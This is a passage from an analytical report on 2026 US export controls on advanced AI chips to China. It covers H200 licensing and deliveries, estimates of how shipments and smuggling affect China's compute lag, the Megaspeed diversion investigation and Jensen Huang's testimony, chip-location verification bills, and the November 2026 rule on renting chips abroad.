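| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Below both |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Below both |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Above both |
| Nvidia B300 | 56,000 | 8,000 | Above both |

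The MI325X falls under the limit by 81 points of TPP, so officials seem to have set the limit to fit chips that already existed. The presumption of denial still applies to Blackwell chips such as the B200 and B300, and to the next generation, Vera Rubin, which Nvidia had begun shipping by November 2026.

The rule also limits the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau to half of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers for use in the United States. The American total covers shipments from the date the product first went on sale to the date of the application. If American customers have received a million H200s, for example, Nvidia can send China up to 500,000. Sales of Blackwells in America do not raise the limit for H200s. A new chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, could not qualify because it would have no American sales.

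The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. This requirement adopts the main idea of the GAIN AI Act but gives American customers no right to buy first. It also relies heavily on the exporter's own account. TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so the promise about capacity is very hard to keep when TSMC's factories are full.

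The licences also bar military and intelligence users from using the chips, even over a network. The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other countries. A buyer that rents out the chips must also promise that, unless BIS agrees, nobody will share the parameters of a model trained on them with users the licence does not name. Read literally, that would stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from training an open-weight model on its licensed chips and publishing it. It is unclear how BIS would discover a breach, because a finished model does not reliably show which chips it was trained on.

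Finally, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment and confirm that the chips match their stated specifications. The laboratory can detect a chip that is faster than its label, but it cannot determine who will use the chip. The testing requirement also lets the government tax the chips. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips from Taiwan must now enter the United States for testing before they go on to China, and Trump placed a 25 per cent import duty on them the day before the rule took effect.

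The easing applies only to exports from the United States to China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in, say, Malaysia still faces the presumption of denial.

The bureau says the conditions are meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Sullivan had wanted as large a lead as possible. Under the new wording, the United States could sell many chips and still meet its aim, as long as it stayed ahead.

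### Licences and deliveries

For months no H200s reached China. On 24 February David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, reportedly including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but none had received any, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

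The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing had begun to grant import licences case by case, much as Washington did with export licences. Washington was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these still had to stay outside the mainland, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

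Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that those chips were to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. An H200 can draw 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need 420 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers.

Two unnamed people said in early November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports, even though Chinese technology companies wanted the chips (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

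Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 chips. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the three months to 25 October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips, while 600,000 would have brought in at least $15 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the two people may have been wrong about its size.

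On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company's forecasts included no further licensed Hopper sales to China. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported the next day that the company had stopped shipping the chips.

Two days after Kress spoke, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published confidential licensing records in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved about a quarter of them. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the 879,868 approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba.

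Both companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, treated the approvals as a scandal. But the Pentagon listed some buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences, as Inquisitr notes, and being listed does not by itself make a company a "military end user" under the export rules. The records do show that officials were ready to supply China's largest technology companies, which are best able to turn chips into frontier models.

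As of early December 2026, Chinese companies held licences for far more chips than they had received. The US government still decided which chips they could buy, but the Chinese government was doing more than the US to limit how many they bought.

### Whether sales keep China dependent

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that the United States gains by selling chips to China. He says the revenue pays for the research that keeps American chips ahead. He also says Chinese programmers who use Nvidia's chips keep writing for CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming them, and so stay tied to an American company. A ban, in his view, gives Huawei a huge market without its strongest competitor. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser when Trump approved the H200, made much the same case for selling older chips. He argued that they would take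 sales away from Huawei while the best chips stayed out of China.

The claim about revenue is weak at present, because Nvidia is not short of money for research. Its total revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter in which it sold China those $2.4 billion of Hoppers, so China contributed about 2 per cent. Its operating expenses that quarter, including research, were $9.2 billion, while it returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders.

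China could matter more to Nvidia if both governments allowed the sales. If all 3.4 million chips had been H200s at $27,000 each, they would have been worth about $92 billion, or a fifth of a year's revenue at the current rate. That would be a noticeable loss for Nvidia, but its sales have doubled in a year with almost none to China, and it assumed no revenue from AI chips there in its August forecast.

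Huang's point about software is stronger. Much of the code that makes a model run fast is specific to one kind of chip, so a developer who leaves Nvidia has to rewrite and retest it. Developers who switch find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them, which makes switching easier for the next company. When the United States blocks sales of Nvidia's chips to China, it pushes Chinese engineers to do this work.

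Kyle Chan, who studies China at Brookings, told a House committee in April that the controls had led Chinese AI developers to work with the chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon on combining their hardware and software (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had 41 per cent of it. Chan concludes that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term.

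That is an argument against having imposed the controls, but lifting some of them in 2026 would not necessarily undo the effect. In 2014 China announced its plan to lead the world in chips. Chan says that the first Trump administration's restrictions and then the rules of 2022 and 2023 "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear", and the country's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls. Chinese leaders have seen Washington permit the H20, forbid it and permit it again within two years. Cutting back their own programme because the H200 is available for the moment would be a considerable risk.

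Sacks conceded much of this within days of the decision. Particle.news' *Congress Demands H200 Export Rationale* reports him saying that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted to make its own chips. American sales can expose Huawei to competition in China only if Beijing lets the chips in, and Beijing can use import licences to protect Huawei as effectively as Washington's export bans did.

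A further difficulty is whether H200s sold in China replace Huawei chips or add to them. Chan identifies factory capacity as the main near-term limit on Chinese chipmaking. As long as Huawei can sell everything its factories produce, H200s add to China's chip supply. If Huawei had spare capacity, each H200 sold in China might instead deprive it of an order and of money for its next design.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House's China committee, also doubted that Huawei was as strong a competitor as supporters of the sale believed. According to Particle.news, he cited reports in his letter to Lutnick that a chip behind Huawei's apparent gains had been obtained illicitly through shell companies. If so, Huawei's progress was weaker evidence of what Chinese factories could do unaided.

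The arrangement of August 2026 may suit Beijing better than either a ban or free trade. Beijing can let in a limited number of H200s to supply a few leading developers with good chips, and leave everyone else to buy from Chinese makers. The United States would then add to Chinese compute and gain little of the dependence that Huang promises. The developers who receive H200s stay partly dependent, because they have to buy them from an American company and program them with CUDA, but they are also the developers whose progress worries Washington most.

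Mast made the opposing case at a hearing in January, saying that China would "likely overtake us in the AI arms race" if Nvidia's chips were "sold freely" there, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The rule is far more restrictive than free sale, and witnesses at the same hearing played down fears that China was about to take the lead. But they agreed that more access to American chips could greatly strengthen China's AI and armed forces.

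Mast had already introduced a bill, the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress notice of any sale of chips at least as capable as the H20 to an adversary. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) compares this to the oversight of arms sales. Roll Call (2026) reported that his committee approved the bill on 21 January by 42 votes to 2, despite opposition from the White House. So the sales had few defenders on the committee in either party, although Congress had just dropped the milder GAIN AI Act.

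### How far a shipment moves the compute ratio

The size of the effect depends on how much compute China already has. Suppose that China's is equal to 3 million H200s and America's to 21 million. These totals are invented, but they give the compute ratio of 7 found in Epoch's count. If BIS's licences were all for H200s and China received every one, it would have the equivalent of about 3.88 million, and the ratio would fall to

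21 / 3.88 = 5.4

To turn this into months, take the formula for the lag and change only the follower's compute. The American total cancels out, which leaves

reduction in lag, in years = ln(1 + s/C) / ln g

where s is the shipment, C is what China had before and g is the yearly growth of effective compute. With g at 16, as before, the licensed chips would shorten the lag by about five weeks.

| Shipment | Number of H200s | Compute ratio afterwards | Reduction in lag |
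|---|---|---|---|
| August deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent | 20,000 | 6.95 | 1 day |
| Roughly what $2.4 billion buys | 90,000 | 6.8 | 4 days |
| Everything BIS approved | 879,868 | 5.4 | 1.1 months |
| Everything companies requested | 3,400,000 | 3.3 | 3.3 months |

If China started with half as much compute, the approved chips would shorten the lag by two months. If supplying those chips left fewer for American buyers, which the supply certificates are supposed to prevent, the ratio would fall slightly further, to 5.2.

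The gain also shrinks over time. If China's other compute grew fourfold in the following year, to the equivalent of 12 million H200s, the licensed chips would add only 7 per cent to it and shorten the lag by about nine days. To keep the benefit, China would need to buy more chips each year, and Washington would have to keep raising both the quantity and the quality of the chips it allows.

National totals do not show, however, what a shipment can do for one company. By the rough estimate made earlier for Kimi K3, about 7,000 H800s could have completed its main training run in 90 days. An H200 calculates as fast as an H800, so the 10,000 that ByteDance received in August could do the same work in about nine weeks. If Tencent could use all 150,000 of the H200s licensed for it efficiently, they would do it in just over four days, leaving plenty of capacity for preliminary experiments and for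 serving customers.

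## Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed investigation

Only some of the restricted chips in China were exported there under licence, and others were diverted from buyers elsewhere. The best-known suspected case of diversion involves Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had announced no charges against it by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

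### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed took less than three years to become the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. At the time, a Singapore company could buy restricted chips without an American licence if it was not really a Chinese company and did not pass the chips on to China. MEXC reported that American investigators have been asking whether Megaspeed met both conditions.

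The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, from October 2025, describes a near-empty office in Singapore, a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur and a data centre in Malaysia. Nvidia replied that its staff had visited Megaspeed several times and found no evidence of diversion, and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Two months later, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported far more hardware than its known data centres seemed to be running. Nvidia's and Bloomberg's accounts could both be accurate, because a visitor can confirm that a data centre is working without establishing that it contains every server the company bought.

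Reuters later reviewed Megaspeed's internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They add up to $13.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The total includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions, so it is not the amount Megaspeed spent on chips, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The largest equipment orders are more informative. The last column below assumes eight chips per server and, judging by the price of a module, 72 per GB300 module.

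| Equipment ordered | Units | Value | Price per unit | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 3,450 | $843 million | $244,000 | 27,600 |
| H200 servers | 3,066 | $746 million | $243,000 | 24,500 |
| GB300 modules | 249 | $804 million | $3.2 million | 17,900 |

If suppliers filled all these orders, Megaspeed received about 70,000 chips with the computing power of roughly 97,000 H100s. That is 14 times what would have been needed to complete Kimi K3's main training run in 90 days.

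The records do not show any hardware reaching China, and Reuters could not establish which orders suppliers had filled or who used the equipment. Some entries suggest that Megaspeed was instead renting out computing power. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, appears repeatedly as a customer. One of Apex's agreements covers 2,248 computing modules, and one of Megaspeed's orders was for exactly 2,248 H200 servers. The match suggests that Megaspeed ordered those servers to rent to Alibaba. Renting chips abroad was largely legal at the time, though a 2023 rule restricted shipments of chips acquired on a Chinese company's behalf.

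### The investigations

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity, according to a joint statement that the Department of Justice (2026) published on 17 November. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

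Nvidia's list may not have cut off Megaspeed's supply. According to Megaspeed's records, the GB300 order dates from July 2025, a month after the listing. The seller was Aivres Systems, a California server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023. Nvidia can refuse to deal with Megaspeed, but to cut off its supply, Nvidia also has to know what server makers do with its chips. Nvidia told Reuters that it did not plan to sell to Aivres.

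A more serious allegation came in November 2026, when the New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had given permission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, reports that the investigation then stalled. But according to Public Trust Tracker's fuller summary, the staff refused to meet the lawyer, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book", and Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request. The order of events does not establish that Nvidia caused the pause.

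Singapore asked the American authorities for assistance in September 2025 and said it received little. It had already asked Malaysia and the United States for information in a separate fraud case, over servers that probably contained Nvidia chips and had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. Fortune (2025) reported that the minister K. Shanmugam said Singapore did not know whether the servers had stayed there.

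### Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, whom American officials reportedly suspected of spying for China. Reuters could not verify the accusation, and China called it a smear. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, 11 days after he resigned.

Within hours the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies, including Apex, to its Entity List, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything covered by American export rules, which BIS will refuse by default. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department did not say in the rule that any diversion had taken place. Alibaba disputed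 Apex's listing and said Apex had never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions. Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) reports that the American and Singaporean investigations of Megaspeed both continued.

Stronger evidence that restricted chips had reached China appeared four days later. Bloomberg found loan documents describing a GB300 rack at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Shuoyao, a Shanghai company, had offered the rack as collateral, and the documents included its serial number. A second company had described a server with Blackwell chips in documents for another loan, according to a Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg report (Sizov, 2026). Jensen Huang had once said such systems were too big to smuggle, and a GB300 rack can weigh more than 1,500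 kilograms.

The documents do not show that Megaspeed supplied the rack. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced the rack to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, and that Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". So there is good evidence that someone broke the export rules, but much less evidence of who did.

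### The hearing of 3 December

Members of the House questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports his defence that Nvidia had not known about diversion. A Republican senator has asked for the Commerce Department's letters to the company, which would help to test that claim. The May 2025 request for records shows that Nvidia knew from then on that officials were interested in Megaspeed, but not what the company knew when it made its earlier sales.

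Two days later Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. He told senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). This was a considerable change from 2025, when the company denied there was any evidence of smuggling.

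The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that diversion and remote access were both helping Chinese developers. Its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify his sales to China, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Lawmakers also said that the testimony of Nvidia's general counsel had differed from Huang's, ABC News reported. No court or agency has found that Huang or Nvidia broke the law.

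The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said on television on 6 December that the Justice Department had no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang. He blamed brokers who he said had lied and falsified records to get servers into China, according to *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes* (Stanciuc, 2026). On the same programme, the chairman of the House's China committee called Huang's testimony "not credible". Blanche's statement carries less weight if his department did not look for evidence, and three people told Reuters that it had conducted no formal investigation of Huang before Blanche first cleared him in November, according to *Todd Blanche cleared Nvidia CEO without ever opening formal probe into him* (Raw Story, 2026).

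### Counting smuggled chips

If the charges are true, criminal cases give a minimum for the scale of smuggling. According to the joint statement of 17 November, prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 people in six investigations over semiconductors worth "billions of dollars" in total. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with illegally sending China $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet that cited NBC. At $244,000 per H100 server, the price in Megaspeed's records, that sum would buy about 10,000 servers, or 82,000 chips.

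Prosecutions cover only the smugglers who are caught, so estimates of total smuggling involve guesswork and can have wide ranges. In 2025, CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

SemiAnalysis has published a much larger figure. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Each chip needs about 1.4 to 2 kilowatts once its share of the server, network and cooling is included, so by this reference's own arithmetic

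1.5 million kilowatts / 2 kilowatts = 750,000 chips

1.5 million kilowatts / 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 1.1 million chips

The lower number fits Blackwell chips, which use more power, and the higher one fits Hoppers. At the prices in Megaspeed's records, about $30,000 for a Hopper and $45,000 for a GB300 chip, either number of chips would cost roughly $33 billion. Amodei had expected smugglers to struggle to hide even $10 billion. If SemiAnalysis is right, the size of the trade did not prevent it. However, Amodei was writing about well-enforced controls, and the smugglers may have spread their shipments over several years.

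### What trade statistics can and cannot show

SemiAnalysis has long counted more chips leaving the countries that make them than it can find in data centres outside China. Its public evidence comes from customs records, in which China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China.

A difference of that size can arise without smuggling. Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes a server and sells it to a company in Malaysia, which later sells it to a buyer in China. Taiwan records exports by destination, so its statistics list the server as an export to Malaysia, while China records imports by where they were made and lists it as an import from Taiwan. Both records are correct, and the server could be an ordinary one that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues accept that mismatches are normal and that this customs category includes ordinary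 servers.

They therefore look at price, dividing the value of the servers linked to Indonesia and Malaysia by the number of servers. The average is $350,000 to $450,000 each, and it rose sharply in 2026. An ordinary server costs a small fraction of that. Megaspeed's records list an eight-chip Hopper server at about $244,000, so the average is too high even for a shipment made up entirely of Hopper servers but is consistent with servers containing newer chips. The price evidence is the strongest part of the argument, because country-of-origin rules can change where a server appears to come from but can't raise its price.

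However, the public trade statistics account for less than 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in them for 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that is about 220,000 chips, which would need 0.3 to 0.45 gigawatts. The other 1 gigawatt or more has to come from earlier years or from routes these statistics miss. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States, but they share much of the supporting data only with paying subscribers, so outsiders cannot check it.

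Several mistakes could make the total too high. One is counting H800s and H20s that China bought legally as smuggled. Chips missing from known data centres may also be in warehouses, waiting for electricity, or in data centres that nobody has reported. Because the method subtracts one very large number from another, small errors can change the result a lot. If factories had shipped 15 million chips and analysts overlooked 5 per cent of 14 million installed outside China, they would wrongly count 700,000 chips as missing. Customs officials can also make the average price misleading by counting a whole rack as one server. The total could instead be too low if analysts missed smuggled chips whose paperwork describes them as something else.

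The prosecutions, the Shanghai loan papers and Huang's testimony make large-scale smuggling hard to doubt. The total seems likely to be in the hundreds of thousands of chips, though the evidence for a million is much weaker.

Even a million smuggled chips would have a limited effect on the lag. In the earlier example, which gave China the equivalent of 3 million H200s, adding 1.1 million smuggled Hoppers shortens the lag by 1.3 months, and adding 750,000 smuggled GB300s shortens it by 2.1 months. This assumes that the starting figure included no smuggled chips. The Hoppers would shorten the lag slightly more than all the chips BIS had licensed for China.

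### How enforcement works and what limits it

BIS relies heavily on exporters to check their customers. Exporters ask who will use the chips and where, compare the names with official lists, and look for signs that the buyer is misrepresenting itself. BIS can ask for sales records, inspect a buyer's premises, put a company on the Entity List, or pass a case to prosecutors.

Checking paperwork works badly against people willing to lie. Blanche said brokers had falsified records, and Megaspeed passed Nvidia's checks on its ownership. The more companies a server passes through, the less its maker knows about where it is. An inspector could do better by comparing the serial numbers on the racks with those on every invoice, but that takes time and a complete set of invoices, some from companies in other countries.

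BIS has few people to do this work. In 2025 it had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, where Megaspeed alone had projects in several countries. Its agents also need the permission and help of local authorities, whose laws may not forbid what American rules do. According to the departments' joint statement, penalties in export cases have risen eighteenfold since the Biden administration. Higher fines may deter companies with assets in the United States, but they have less effect on a shell company that can disappear.

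Enforcement is also slow. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, inspected it in June 2025 and blacklisted it 17 months later. By then Nvidia had released a new generation of chips. Prosecutors have good reasons to be careful, and a blacklisting can warn a suspect too early. But a developer that gets diverted chips can train several models in 17 months and still have them after a conviction.

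### Verifying where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would make exporters verify the location of advanced chips after selling them. One method is to have a trusted computer send the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × reply time / 2

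If a chip responds to a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because a signal would need at least 25 milliseconds to get there and back. A slow response proves little, since a congested network also causes delay. The method also cannot pinpoint a chip near a border. A chip that is never connected to the internet cannot respond, but inspectors would at least know to ask about it.

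Chipmakers have reportedly said different things in public and in private about whether such checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country each chip is in. Customers choose to use the tool, whereas a smuggler would try to defeat it, so it only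 partly supports Foster's account. Three security companies that support the bill make location technology and would profit from the bill's passage.

The Chip Security Act is less demanding than its name suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism and lets it accept "periodic" inspections instead of signals from the chip. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that a company with notice of an inspection could move servers in or out beforehand, and she recommends random visits, as in nuclear inspections. The objection is a good one, though the department could write a stricter rule than the bill requires.

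As of November 2026, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the House had passed its version of the defence bill by October, and that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. Negotiators expected to produce a final text in December. Even if they include the Chip Security Act, its deadlines would let most exporters ship chips without the mechanism until late 2027, and the Act would not locate chips already in China.

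Location checks would also miss Chinese developers who use chips over a network, because a chip rented in Malaysia is still at its declared location. BIS addressed this in a separate rule on 19 November 2026, which requires licences for much of this rental and for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

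## The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in Malaysia or another third country. A non-Chinese operator bought the servers and kept them in its own data centre. Engineers in Beijing logged in over the internet, uploaded their training text, ran the job and downloaded the finished model. No chips entered China, and the files were easy to transfer. A 10-gigabit connection can carry all of Kimi K3's parameters in about 21 minutes. Uploading thirty trillion tokens of training text, at roughly four bytes each, would take a little over a day.

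### Why renting was legal

American export rules cover goods, software and technical knowledge that someone sends abroad or hands over. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that the rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Nobody was renting chips to train frontier models then. BIS still held this view when it restricted AI chips in 2022, so a customer who could not own a restricted chip could still use one remotely. Officials closed this gap three years after CSET pointed it out.

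Some of the delay may have been deliberate. The Wall Street Journal reported that giant Malaysian data centres had become a key source of Nvidia compute for China's leading AI companies. Responding to that report in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, the blogger Michael Parekh (2026) argues that the US government largely chose this arrangement, and for good reasons.

The arrangement had advantages for Washington. Nvidia made the sale, and the chips stayed in countries where American officials have some influence. An operator can also cut off a customer who rents, which is impossible once the chips themselves are in China. But the customer keeps every model it has already trained, and until it is cut off it competes with American developers on the same hardware.

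### How much compute Chinese developers rented

Remote access gave China the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026 and would have given it 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site citing the South China Morning Post. The Institute for Progress estimated in October that remote access could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, as Chan Ho-him of the Associated Press reported in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). If the 2.8 million and the one-third share come from the same study, as seems likely, China would have had the equivalent of about 8.4 million H100s in total by then.

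A million H100s is more than all the chips BIS had licensed for China and near the top of the estimated range for smuggled chips. Renting may therefore have been the largest source of restricted American compute for Chinese developers. But the estimates are rough, because rental contracts are private and an operator's customer may be renting for someone else.

Companies are hard to rank by how much they relied on renting. Megaspeed's records suggest that Alibaba was a large customer, through its Singapore subsidiary. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that everyone in China would have less advanced compute after the rule, no matter when they had started leasing or building capacity abroad, which suggests that renting was common among the big companies. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) relays a Reuters story of 12 November,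 based on three unnamed people, that some companies had contacted operators about reserving capacity before Washington acted. The story also said that one major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to do so, and that smaller AI developers were considering it in Southeast Asia.

### How the rule came about

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its existence. In August, three months before Huang resigned, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that officials might share a rule of this kind with industry as soon as September. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported on 12 November that the department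 was finishing the rule, which could help it answer its critics.

BIS released the text a few days later, and the rule took effect on 19 November. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's announcement, describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS will still have to enforce the rule and decide on the licences.

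### The licence for data centres

The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls the chips themselves and does not treat renting them as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies a "significant" amount of compute. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rule also covers companies that meet the same test for Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes.

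"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Dividing by the TPP of each chip gives

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 / 56,000 ≈ 214 B300s

The second number is slightly less than the number of chips in three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. A cluster of 758 H100s could train DeepSeek's V3 in about five months, but by the earlier rough estimate, Kimi K3's main training run would take it more than two years. The limit therefore lets a Chinese company rent enough compute to train a good 2024 model or run many small experiments, but far too little to train a 2026 frontier model.

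A fixed limit becomes looser as methods improve. If algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year, after two years the same 758 chips could match K3's main run in about three and a half months. Frontier models will have improved by then, but a government worried about a particular dangerous capability would have to keep lowering the limit.

The rule counts linked data centres together to stop operators from avoiding the limit by dividing a large cluster among several buildings. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises companies on export rules, explains that data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Read literally, this definition would let a Chinese company rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres without passing the limit in any of them.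 The company could not easily combine the 7,000 chips for one training run without linking the sites, but it could use them to serve customers or to test many ideas at once.

The licence requirement also applies if an operator buys chips for other customers and later gives Chinese companies access above the limit. Export rules often exempt foreign-made products with a small share of American parts, but this rule does not, so it still covers chips installed in a server built in Taiwan. Data centres, exporters and foreign chip factories have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

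### Exceptions and discretion

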